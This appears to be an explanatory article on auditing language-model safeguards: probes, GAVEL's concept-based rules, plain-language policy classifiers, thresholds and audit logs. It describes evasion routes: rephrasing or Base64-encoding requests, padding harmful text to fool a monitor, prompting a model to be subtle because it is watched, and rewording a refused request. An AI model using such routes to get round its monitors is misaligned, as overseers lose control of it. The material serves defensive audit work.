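# Auditing rule-based safeguards for language models

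## What rule-based safeguards are and what an audit must establish

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Companies that offer one to the public surround it with other software, including filters on what users type and on the replies, monitors of the model's internal computation, and limits on the tools it can use. These mechanisms are usually called safeguards or guardrails. Many follow explicit rules that each pair a condition with an action. For instance, if a user asks for help writing a scam email, the system might refuse, show a warning, or let the reply through and record the event.

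An audit of these safeguards is an outsider's check that the rules were in force and did what the company said they did. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

Models also refuse some requests because their developers trained them to, without a separate rule. The developer rewards refusals of harmful requests and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until refusal becomes likely. The weights contain no written rule for an auditor to read, and there is no record of when a condition was met. By contrast, a rule has wording and a start date, and the company can change it overnight without retraining the model. Trained refusal is also fragile. In *Building Production-Ready Probes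 For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judged current training methods not robust enough to stop misuse on their own. They built separate detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the detectors Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, its language model.

Rule-based safeguards still have much of the opacity of trained behavior, because the detector, the component that decides whether a rule's condition holds, is usually a trained classifier. The rule's wording is explicit, but nobody can read a classifier the way they read a sentence.

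### From written rule to review

A safeguard of this kind works as a chain: a written rule, a detector, a trigger, an action, a log entry and a review. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical retail bank that buys a model from a provider, trains it further on its own customer-service transcripts and offers it to customers with questions about mortgages. Suppose the bank worries that people will use this assistant to write phishing messages, which trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away personal details. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system of rules over concepts detected inside a model, offers a rule that the bank could adopt. In ordinary words, the rule is to refuse if the model is creating content and is also directing someone to click,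 to grant something or to hand over personal information.

The detector has to decide whether that condition holds, and in GAVEL it does so from the model's activations. These are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text, several thousand of them for each token at each layer of a small current model. A classifier trained to read one property from them is a probe. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe multiplies each token's activations *x* by a list of learned weights *w* and averages the results over the *n* tokens of the text:

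score = (1/*n*) · (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

The software converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and the safeguard acts if that number is above a threshold. A probe adds little cost because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the bill. Kramár and colleagues also combine the two methods, using the probe for clear cases and a language model for those that score between a lower and an upper threshold. An auditor of this combined system needs both thresholds and the instructions given to the second model.

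The rule fires when the detector judges the whole condition true. This event is the trigger, and the action should follow from it. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live traffic, distinguishes inline probes, which can cut off a reply while the model is writing it, from asynchronous ones. If the bank's phishing detector runs asynchronously, the customer may already have the message when the rule fires. The engines that serve language models also process tokens from many customers' requests in one pass, and the arrangement changes at every step, so the software must track which activations belong to which customer. A mistake there would put one customer's trigger in another customer's record.

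The log entry records the event, and a person reviews it and decides whether to do anything more. Failures at different points in this chain can look the same from outside. If a phishing email gets out, the bank may have switched the rule off or set the threshold too high, or the rule may have triggered but the refusal never reached the customer.

### Accountability, transparency and auditability

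The case for letting an outsider find the break rests on accountability, a word that people use loosely. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly, for public bodies in the European Union, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences may be as informal as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often can't punish anyone but can expose a failure to those who can. Bovens does insist that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

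In the example, the bank is the actor, and the forum might be a financial regulator or a court. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) applies Bovens's definition to audits of language models and finds that it tacitly assumes whoever explains a system also controls it. The bank doesn't fit this assumption because it gets its model from a provider that can alter or withdraw it, yet the bank still has to answer for the model.

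Transparency, which means that people can see something, is weaker than accountability. In Bovens's terms, open information helps a forum but doesn't guarantee that any forum will look at it. Transparency also differs from auditability, which means that someone can check a claim. If the bank prints its phishing rule on its website, the rule is transparent, but no visitor can tell from the page whether it was running on the third of March. In *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), *auditability* in the general sense covers the characteristics, processes and design features of a system that make auditing possible. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe auditing as the process of reconstructing what happened, auditability as the property of the system that lets an auditor do so, and accountability as the goal.

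A system can be auditable with little public transparency. Publishing a threshold might help a fraudster word a request to stay below it, but an auditor bound to secrecy could still inspect the threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts with deep access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of leading AI companies, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

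Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires a checkable claim to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our assistant blocks phishing" specifies none of these. A checkable version might read, "In March, on the mortgage channel, every conversation that scored above the threshold under version 3 of the phishing rule ended in a refusal, as the detector's log and the separate log of delivered replies will show." One authenticated exception contradicts this claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every conversation in scope and that each one conforms. In any other case the verdict is "undecidable", and the audit names the missing record.

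The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original and does not cover whether the messages were phishing. According to Zhao, records alone cannot settle rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information. Nian and colleagues likewise limit their framework to conditions that a machine can check from recorded fields. Records can show that a score passed a threshold and that a refusal followed, but finding out whether the score tracked phishing requires reading conversations or running tests. An audit of a rule-based safeguard therefore needs to check the records and also read conversations or run tests, because good results from one kind of work do not replace the other.

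### The questions an auditor must answer

For the bank's rule, or any like it, the auditor has to establish:

- which rule text and threshold were in force at a given time, and on which version of the model;
- who approved them;
- whether the detector applies the rule as written;
- whether the rule fired when it should have;
- whether the log is complete;
- what anyone did after a trigger.

An audit should record the model version along with the threshold, because the same threshold can flag a different share of prompts when the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probes or thresholds. Across 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it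 rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, so a check on ranking alone would have missed the problem. An auditor who checked only the threshold in the configuration file would have wrongly concluded that the safeguard had not changed.

A model's name may not be enough to identify its version. Facchini tested language models as investment advisers for bias towards some founders in September 2025 and again a year later. Only one of the four original models was still available under its old identifier by the same route, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Bias in investment advice is a different property from the reliability of a phishing detector, but an audit of either describes the model only as it was when tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings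 hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

A threshold needs approval because it is a policy decision. Raising it spares honest customers some refusals but lets more phishing through, and somebody at the bank should have weighed these effects. In a scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, the bank receives a complaint about unsuitable mortgage advice months after deploying the assistant. The investigators then need the model version, prompt templates, rollout settings, approvals and any emergency fixes, which in many companies are scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

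GAVEL shows how a written rule can differ from the rule that the software runs. Its readable phishing rule mentions a directive to "grant", but the logical formula that Rozenfeld and colleagues give as its equivalent uses the concept "Provide/Give", even though their vocabulary has a separate entry for "Grant/Approve". This is probably a slip of notation, and harmless in a research paper, but it could matter in a bank. A message urging someone to approve a login request on their phone fits the rule that the risk committee read but might not match the one in the software. An auditor has to compare the two versions, and then test whether the detector for each concept responds to that concept.

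### Counting hits and false alarms

To check whether the rule fired when it should have, an auditor measures two rates. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real violations that the safeguard flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. On test conversations in English, Rozenfeld and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 0.95 for phishing and a false positive rate that rounded to zero, even though the harmless conversations covered similar subjects to the harmful ones. On two collections of ordinary conversations, GAVEL's false positive rates were 0.008 and 0.088. The table applies these figures to an invented month at the bank, with 100 phishing requests and 100,000 harmless conversations.

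| | Rule fires | Rule does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations, at a rate of 0.008 | 800 | 99,200 | 100,000 |
| Harmless conversations, at a rate of 0.088 | 8,800 | 91,200 | 100,000 |

About one trigger in nine is real phishing at the lower false positive rate, and about one in ninety-four at the higher. These numbers are illustrative, because Rozenfeld and colleagues report the rates on ordinary conversations for GAVEL as a whole, not for the phishing rule alone. But for any rule, when violations are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most of the people flagged are innocent.

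Some of those false alarms would come from the rule rather than the detector. For example, a customer's request for an email telling her solicitor to click on a link to the survey report meets the condition exactly as written, so a more accurate detector would still flag it.

The five missed requests are harder to find. They didn't trigger the rule, so they don't appear in a log of triggers, and an auditor who has only that log can't calculate the true positive rate. Calculating it requires either a sample of conversations that didn't trigger the rule or the auditor's own test messages.

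A rule may also trigger without leaving a log entry, which is a different problem from a missed detection. Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. Signatures and similar protections help to show that nobody altered an entry, but they can't reveal one that nobody wrote. To find missing entries, the auditor needs a second record from another source, such as the bank's own count of the refusals its web server delivered. A log can also omit fields, and Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy check requires an omitted field, the check stays undecidable however many events the log holds. For example, if the bank never recorded the threshold in force, the logged scores won't show whether the rule should have fired.

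Ojewale and colleagues would have the log record who examined an incident after the trigger, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what follow-up they owed. The log should also include the events around the trigger. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, then sends it with a person's approval. If the log omits the blocked attempt and the approval, an auditor can't tell a clean execution from one that got around the policy. At the bank, a customer whose phishing request is refused could likewise reword it and try again, and a reviewer who opens only the entry for the refusal would count the safeguard as having worked.

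## Rules over concepts detected inside the model

A log entry that reads "phishing, score 0.93" explains little about why a safeguard stopped a bank customer. A suspicious link, a request for a password, or just the tone of the email could have produced that score. GAVEL (Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic) splits the single judgement into smaller ones. It detects named concepts, such as "threaten", "taxation" and "create content", and people write rules that combine them. When a rule fires, the log can show which concepts satisfied it and at which words each appeared.

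The detector works from activations because text is easy to disguise. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that a user can defeat a rule about wording by rephrasing a request, swapping in look-alike characters or encoding the message in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. Another reason to use activations is a growing concern at Anthropic, which Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will miss problems, because more of the newest models' reasoning now happens without appearing in words.

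### The concepts and the detector

Rozenfeld and colleagues call each concept a cognitive element. They define 23 of them, in four groups:

| Group | Cognitive elements |
|---|---|
| Directives to the user | c1 buy, c2 click/enter, c3 download/install, c4 go somewhere, c5 grant/approve, c6 provide/give, c7 send/transfer |
| Tasks of the model | c8 create content, c9 build trust, c10 write database queries |
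| Behaviour of the model | c11 engage emotionally, c12 threaten, c13 spread hate speech, c14 masquerade as human, c15 sycophantic, c16 conspiratorial |
| Topics | c17 taxation, c18 incorrect database syntax, c19 electoral politics, c20 personal information, c21 payment tools, c22 LGBTQ+, c23 ethnoracial identity |

For each concept, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write example texts and used 300 samples to train the detector. The software puts a sentence from this set into a prompt template meant to elicit the concept, runs the model on it and records the activations. Organisations can share the example texts, which work with any model, but the activations are specific to one model, so each model's owner has to collect them again.

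GAVEL uses the output of the attention step, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. It joins these outputs from the middle and later layers into one list of numbers for each token. The team also tried activations from the other main part of the layer, which gave a list four times as long and worse results. With these activations, the rule against racist content caught 31% of violations. With attention outputs, it caught all of them, and the false positive rate on a set of harmless conversations fell from 0.204 to 0.010. One comparison lists the layers as 13 to 26 and another as 13 to 27. Programming languages often leave out the last number of a range, which may explain the difference, but anyone rebuilding the detector for an audit would need to know which layers were used.

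The detector is a small recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence in order and keeps some memory of what came before. It takes in five tokens at a time and produces 23 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each concept. The numbers don't have to add up to one, so "threaten" and "taxation" can both be high on the same word.

Each training example counts as showing one concept and none of the other 22. This assumption is crude, since the definition of "threaten" includes threats of tax consequences, and a sentence containing one is presumably also about taxation. The team responds that in 54% of its evaluation conversations, at least two concepts passed their thresholds on the same token. The detector can therefore report concepts together, although the figure doesn't show whether those reports were right.

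Rozenfeld and colleagues list as an advantage that an owner can change the safeguards without retraining the model or the detector. This holds for a new rule over existing concepts, but to add a concept, the owner has to give the detector a new output and train it again. Because one network produces all the outputs, retraining could also change the old ones. If someone added "cryptocurrency" in April, an auditor who tested "threaten" in March would have reason to test it again.

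### From tokens to a trigger

A rule has to combine concepts that may appear at different moments, so GAVEL keeps a running list, the presence vector, with one entry *s*(*c*) for each concept *c*:

*s*(*c*) = 1 if concept *c* passed its threshold at any of the last *N* tokens, and 0 otherwise

The rule for phishing is *c*8 ∧ (*c*2 ∨ *c*6 ∨ *c*20), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant for an email telling people their accounts are locked. The probabilities below are invented, and every concept has a threshold of 0.5.

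| Words just written | c8 create content | c2 click/enter | c6 provide/give | c20 personal information | Rule fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Subject: your account is locked" | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | No |
| "We noticed a problem" | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 | No |
| "Click the link below to" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.09 | Yes |

At the third step, "create content" has dropped below its threshold, but its entry in the presence vector is still 1 because the concept exceeded it earlier. The entry for "click/enter" also becomes 1. The formula is then 1 ∧ (1 ∨ 0 ∨ 0), which is true, so the rule fires before the model has finished the sentence.

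The owner chooses how the software responds. It can stop the model, replace the model's reply with a prepared one, or steer the model by changing its activations to push it away from the behaviour. Sample rules in slides by Rozenfeld and colleagues begin with "alert if", "steer if" and "stop if". But their experiments measured only detection, so the results don't show whether a refusal would have reached the customer in time.

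The rule's answer is yes or no, but an owner may want a dial to trade missed violations against false alarms. For a rule that requires *k* concepts at once, the team defines a score as the geometric mean of their probabilities:

score = (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the score is √(0.95 × 0.90), or about 0.92. With 0.95 and 0.05, it is about 0.22, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.50. One missing concept therefore lowers the score sharply, but the effect is smaller in rules with more concepts. For example, two concepts at 0.95 and a third at 0.05 give about 0.36.

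The formula applies to concepts joined by "and". The phishing rule also has an "or", and one natural way to score it is to split it into three pairs (create content with click, with provide, and with personal information) and take the highest score. The result also depends on which tokens' probabilities are used. In the example above, using the highest probability each concept reached gives a score of 0.92, while using the probabilities at the moment of the trigger, 0.40 and 0.90, gives 0.60. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore block the email under the first method but not the second.

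The score and the yes-or-no rule can also give different results. Concepts at 0.98 and 0.40 have a score of 0.63, which would pass a cutoff of 0.6 even though the second concept is below its own threshold of 0.5. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the bank used the score or the rule to decide.

A log entry for the phishing email could contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 3 March, 10:42, conversation 5817, token 214 |
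| Rule | Phishing, version 3: c8 ∧ (c2 ∨ c6 ∨ c20) |
| Concepts present | Create content, peak 0.95, at "Subject: your account is locked"; click/enter, peak 0.90, at "Click the link below to" |
| Concepts absent | Provide/give, peak 0.11; personal information, peak 0.12 |
| Settings | Threshold 0.5 for each concept; window of the whole conversation |
| Versions | Model, detector and list of concepts |
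| Action | Refuse; reply cut off at token 214 |

An entry like this makes some mistakes easy to see. If the only concept detected besides "create content" had been "personal information", and it had been detected on the customer's own date of birth, a reviewer could recognise the false alarm in seconds. With only a score of 0.92, the reviewer would have had to go back through the whole conversation.

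The concept names may also be less reliable than they look. "Threaten" is people's label for one output of a trained network, and an auditor can't tell from the log whether that output responds to threats or to something that often accompanied threats in the 300 examples. The published results are for whole rules, apart from a comparison of individual concepts across layers. A rule with several alternatives can therefore count as a success even if it catches a real phishing email for the wrong reason, such as "personal information" firing on a link.

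### Reading the rules before running them

An auditor can find several problems in these rules by reading them. For example, the phishing formula has c6, "provide/give", where the readable rule has "grant". This mismatch appears in both the main text of the GAVEL paper and its table of rules, so a typing error in one place doesn't explain it.

The mismatch is bigger in the last part of the rule. In the readable version, personal information is the object of a directive, meaning that the email contains an instruction to give it away. The formula uses *c*20, a topic that requires only that sensitive personal data be present. Suppose a customer asks for help with her CV, which includes her address and date of birth. The model is creating content and the data is present, so *c*8 ∧ *c*20 is true and the rule fires. Under the readable version it would not, because a CV contains no instruction to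 hand over anything. A mortgage assistant routinely handles dates of birth and incomes, so the formula could block a lot of ordinary work that the risk committee never meant to forbid.

Rozenfeld and colleagues describe a readable syntax that compiles deterministically into formulas. The same text always gives the same formula, but that formula can still differ from what a reader took the text to mean. An auditor has to compile the approved text, compare the result with the formula in the running system, and look up the definition and training examples of each concept in the formula. An outsider could do much of this for GAVEL, because the team has released its code and data.

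Other rules match their descriptions but cover more than they were meant to. The table lists four of them with harmless conversations that would satisfy them as written.

| Rule | Intended target | A harmless conversation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Create content ∧ electoral politics | Election propaganda | A student's civics essay about how parties choose candidates |
| Write database queries ∧ incorrect database syntax | SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query | Help with a beginner's broken query |
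| Threaten ∧ taxation | Scammers posing as tax officials | A warning that filing late can lead to a fine |
| Engage emotionally ∧ (any directive ∨ payment tools) ∧ (build trust ∨ masquerade as human) | Romance scams | A companion chatbot with a human persona that compliments a lonely user and suggests a walk in the park |

Whether the detector would flag these conversations depends on what it learned from its examples. It may have learned that a polite warning about fines is not a threat. The civics essay is a clearer case because it plainly contains both concepts. Firing on it would be correct if the owner's policy was to keep the model away from elections altogether. The auditor has to ask for the policy, because it can't be inferred from the formula.

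The window causes a different kind of error. In most of the experiments *N* covered the entire conversation, so a concept that appeared once counted as present until the end. A customer might ask for a complaint letter to a builder in the second turn and give her date of birth for a mortgage quote in the ninth. The phishing rule would then fire, even though the two requests are unrelated.

Suppose two concepts each appear independently in 5% of turns in harmless ten-turn conversations. The chance that both appear somewhere in a conversation is (1 − 0.95¹⁰)², or about 16%, while the chance that they appear together in at least one turn is about 2.5%. A shorter window would avoid most of these accidental matches but would also miss a romance scam in which the scammer builds trust for an hour before asking for money. The window length changes what a rule forbids, so it belongs in the rule's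 version history along with the thresholds.

GAVEL's syntax also allows "not", though none of the nine published rules uses it. An owner might use it to add an exception to a rule, for example to refuse phishing emails unless the conversation is about staff security training. If the rule's window spans the whole conversation, a single sentence about security training would then switch the rule off for the rest of the conversation.

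### What GAVEL takes from Snort and YARA

The rule format comes from network security. Snort (1998) checks network traffic for signs of intrusion, and YARA (2008) checks files for patterns found in malicious software. Both use short written rules that defenders share, so a company can detect an attack that someone else saw first. Rozenfeld and colleagues want the same for language models. Their slides show public rule sets, including one called "Gov. Standard", from which an owner copies and edits rules for its own use. Ahead of the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* described the project as still a research project. Attackers can also read published rules, so whether an owner should publish its own is a separate question.

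A typical YARA rule contains the text or bytes to look for, so two people who run it on the same file should get the same answer. A GAVEL rule contains names of concepts, and what counts as each concept depends on the weights of a detector that each owner trains for its own model. Two banks could therefore adopt the same phishing rule and get different results from the same conversation. The second bank could learn from an audit of the first that the rule was sensibly written, but not whether its own copy worked.

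A rule that refers to a concept by number, such as c6, is meaningless without the list of concepts, and its meaning could change when organisations share it if they number their lists differently. Readable names reduce that risk as long as everyone defines them the same way.

A competing format puts more of the detector into the rule. In a talk summarised in *Glass-Box Security*, Hurd proposed an extension to YARA whose sample rule looks for an intention to delete files. It compares the model's activations at layers 12 and 18 with a stored list of numbers representing "file deletion", and fires if the similarity is above 0.85 and the signal strength is above 0.60. Because the layers and thresholds are written in the rule, any change to them should show up in the rule's history. Each model would still need its own version of the rule, and an auditor would have to check the stored numbers separately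 because they are not in the rule's text.

### How well the rules performed

The team tested nine kinds of misuse: phishing, SQL injection, encouragement of delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda, racist content, and scams involving taxes, romance and online shopping. For each, GPT-4.1 generated 150 conversations with the misuse and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, each lasting 7 to 18 exchanges. The team set aside 50 of the 150 to set the thresholds. Rozenfeld and colleagues report these averages across the nine categories for Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights:

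| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Activation classifier (one output per kind of misuse) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta's moderation model) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| RepBending (trains the model to refuse) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI Moderator | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Circuit Breakers (trains the model to refuse) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
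| CAST (projects activations onto one direction) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Perspective (Google's toxicity scorer) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| JBShield (detects jailbreaks from activations) | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless conversations that the method does not flag.

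The activation classifier is the fairest comparison with GAVEL, because it also works from activations and learned these specific categories. It did nearly as well overall, but it flagged 35% of the harmless conversations that resembled phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. Splitting phishing into concepts does seem to help distinguish it from similar but harmless conversations. In one example, a user asks ordinary questions about database queries, and the assistant mentions that some settings "might return arbitrary results". Every method except GAVEL flagged the conversation as malicious.

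The design of several other comparisons favours GAVEL. Moderation tools such as OpenAI's and Google's look for general categories like hate or toxicity, which may not cover a polite scam about a tax refund. RepBending and Circuit Breakers aren't detectors, so the team asked the altered models to repeat a harmful prompt and counted a refusal as a detection. GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL when it judged the text using definitions of the nine categories. It caught more phishing (0.98 against 0.95) and more tax scams (0.96 against 0.86), but wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless conversations about elections.

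GPT-4 did much worse when an attacker padded the harmful text with unrelated chatter. Its detection rate fell to 0.55 for phishing and 0.12 for delusions, while GAVEL's stayed at 0.86 or higher in every category. The test counts any harmful passage as a success for the attacker, on the assumption that the attacker can strip out the chatter afterwards. Part of GAVEL's advantage probably comes from its long window, since padding can't remove a concept from the presence vector once it is there. The long window is also why GAVEL joins the builder's letter to the mortgage quote. GAVEL was less steady when the attacker told the model that someone was monitoring it and asked it to be subtle. In that test, GAVEL caught 71% of tax scams, while GPT-4 caught 91%.

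GAVEL's results on ordinary conversations are less favorable than its averages. Its false positive rate was 0.088 on UltraChat, a collection of instruction-style chats, and 0.008 on DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. The activation classifier's rates were about 0.03 and zero, respectively. GAVEL was better than the classifier at distinguishing phishing from similar conversations, but it wrongly flagged more unrelated conversations, which make up most of a bank's traffic. One possible cause is that people often ask chatbots to write something. "Create content" would then be present from the start, and the phishing and election rules each need only one more concept.

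The method also worked on three other small models, LLaMA-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, after the team trained a detector for each from the same example texts. It worked in Spanish and Mandarin too, with examples written only in English. Across four categories, true positive rates ran from 0.90 to 0.98 in Spanish and from 0.83 to 0.96 in Mandarin, with false positive rates of 0.02 or less. The detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral-7B took per token, an increase of less than 1%, so the delay is unlikely to be a reason for leaving it out.

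### Weaknesses in the evidence

GPT-4.1 wrote both the examples that trained the detector and the conversations that tested it, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5, checked the conversations. The detector could do well partly by picking up writing habits that the two sets share. Real scammers make spelling mistakes, change their minds and paste in half-finished drafts. The team also tested conversations from outside sources, using a tool in which language models write the concepts, rules and examples from a description. The resulting detector caught 97% of cases in a set about political risk and 91% and 98% in two sets of hate speech, but only 76% in a set about phishing. The team reports no false positive rates for these tests, and a detector that flags nearly everything would also catch most cases.

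The harmless conversations may also have been too easy a test. In the racism category, they include cultural and historical questions about ethnic groups. Someone who asks a question usually isn't asking the model to create content, so these conversations would usually fail to meet one of the rule's conditions. If the election set was similar, the false positive rate of 0.02 doesn't measure how often the rule would flag civics essays. A better test would include conversations that meet all of a rule's conditions but that the rule wasn't meant to catch. The auditor can write these from the rule's formula.

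Reporting the rates to two decimal places also overstates their precision, because each category has 100 violations left for testing. If a rule catches 95 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98. Even if it raises no false alarms in 500 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

Some figures for the same rule differ between experiments:

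| Measure | Comparison of languages (English) | Comparison with GPT-4 | Comparison of activation types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, true positive rate | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Tax scams, true positive rate | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Online shopping scams, false positive rate | Not tested | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The last of these is 0.00 in the main results. Different thresholds, test sets or training runs could explain the gaps, and the gaps don't overturn the general finding that the rules detect most of the generated misuse. But a bank quoting a true positive rate for its phishing rule would have to choose among three, and say which settings its own system shared.

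The reported figures for at least one baseline, Llama Guard, are inconsistent. For delusions, its balanced accuracy and false positive rate imply that it caught about 73% of violations while flagging 1% of harmless conversations. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation outscores a randomly chosen harmless conversation, would then have to be at least 0.73 × 0.99, or about 0.72, but the reported AUC is 0.62. The two results presumably come from different kinds of scores, so the AUC column is an unreliable basis for ranking GAVEL against Llama Guard.

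The team tested four models, all with eight billion weights or fewer and far less capable than the best systems that companies offer to the public. Interest in monitoring activations has since grown. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat on their tasks and describes probes that detect it in real time. *AASE* (2026) describes a framework of lightweight probes whose uses include enforcing company policies. These projects make it more plausible that activations carry usable signals about behaviour, but they don't test GAVEL's combination of shared concepts and written rules.

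### Are Boolean rules too rigid?

Rules that combine concepts with "and" and "or" may not capture human behaviour well. A threat can be implied, and trust can build so gradually that no single sentence counts as building it. Deception is even harder to capture. One rule was written to detect a model that slips advertising into medical advice. It requires healthcare as a topic, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role play. The rule caught 73% of 250 such conversations, compared with 24% for GPT-4, and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100. That is a real improvement, but the rule still missed more than a quarter of the conversations with hidden advertising.

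Rozenfeld and colleagues reply that the rigidity is a strength, because safety-critical settings require exact definitions of what counts as a violation. They add that automation and sharing would spread the work of writing rules, that users can choose the rules that suit them, and that GAVEL can run alongside other safeguards.

The first part of the reply is partly persuasive. Nobody could have found the CV problem by looking at the weights of an ordinary phishing classifier, but here it takes a minute with the formula and a list of definitions. However, only the way the rule combines concepts is exact. "Create content" and "threaten" are as fuzzy as any other trained judgement, so a rule built from them is fuzzy too. Automation also has a drawback. If one language model writes the concepts, the rules and the training examples, and another checks them, a person still has to review the results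 before anyone at the bank can claim to have approved the rule.

An attacker might also try to get a model to carry out a scam without activating the concepts in the rule. The team expects this to be hard, because a tax scam is weaker without a threat, but leaves the experiments to future work. It also suggests trying other ways to detect concepts, including sparse autoencoders, which find recurring patterns in activations without labelled examples.

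Rozenfeld and colleagues say GAVEL supports transparency and auditability, but they didn't test it with auditors. Such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant known errors in a system, such as a mismatched concept or a window that is too long, then give some auditors logs that name the concepts and others logs that show only a score. They could compare how many errors each group found, how long it took, and how often the concept names led people to accept a false alarm as real.

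## Rules written in plain language and applied by a model

A bank that doesn't want to define concepts or train a detector can write its rules in ordinary sentences and have a second language model apply them. The second model reads the policy and the conversation, then returns a verdict, usually with the number of the broken rule and often with a short explanation. The bank can change a rule by editing the text. The model receives the same sentence that the risk committee approved, whereas GAVEL's readable phishing rule didn't match its formula. The auditor's difficulty is instead in determining how the model interprets the approved sentence.

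### From policy text to verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier of this kind, in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and short examples near the boundary. The model works through the policy in a separate reasoning channel, then answers in the format the operator asked for. The fullest format in the guide includes a verdict, a category, the numbers of the relevant rules, a confidence level and a one- or two-sentence rationale.

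The guide includes a sample spam policy that the bank could adopt almost unchanged. Rule SP4.a covers phishing, and its example is a message saying that an account is locked and asking for the password. The policy also has separate labels for spam and for requests to write it, so a customer who pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it's genuine should get a different log entry from a customer who wants to write such an email.

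The sample also contains a mistake. Its severity levels are SP0, SP2, SP3 and SP4, and its rule for unclear cases is to go down one level, so an unclear SP2 would become SP1, which doesn't exist. Ordinary software would probably stop with an error, and somebody would fix it, but a language model is more likely to pick a plausible label, so the log would show a normal-looking verdict.

Hard-coded checks have the opposite strengths. The bank could write a few lines of code that block any reply containing a web address outside its own domains. The code would always give the same result for the same reply, and an auditor with both could confirm it. But a phishing email with a blank space for the link would pass, and no list of forbidden phrases covers every way of asking for a password. OpenAI suggests using code for keyword matches and numerical limits, and the model for satire, coded language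 and borderline cases. Osprey, an open-source rules engine, can combine the two. A hard-coded rule determines when to call gpt-oss-safeguard, and the log records which rule called the model, the category it returned and its rationale.

The model is too slow and expensive to read everything. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its internal version of the model assesses. If the bank did the same, the model would never check a conversation against the written policy if the small classifier had passed over it. An auditor would have to measure how many violations the classifier misses, as well as how well the model applies the rules.

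OpenAI also tested the larger model on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about every policy. The model succeeded on 46.3% of inputs, slightly more than the much larger GPT-5 with reasoning (43.2%). Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. The guide suggests keeping a policy to 400 to 600 tokens, which is about a page of text and far shorter than a bank's full rule book would be. It also warns that each additional policy reduces accuracy somewhat.

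### Finding the exact rules that a conversation broke

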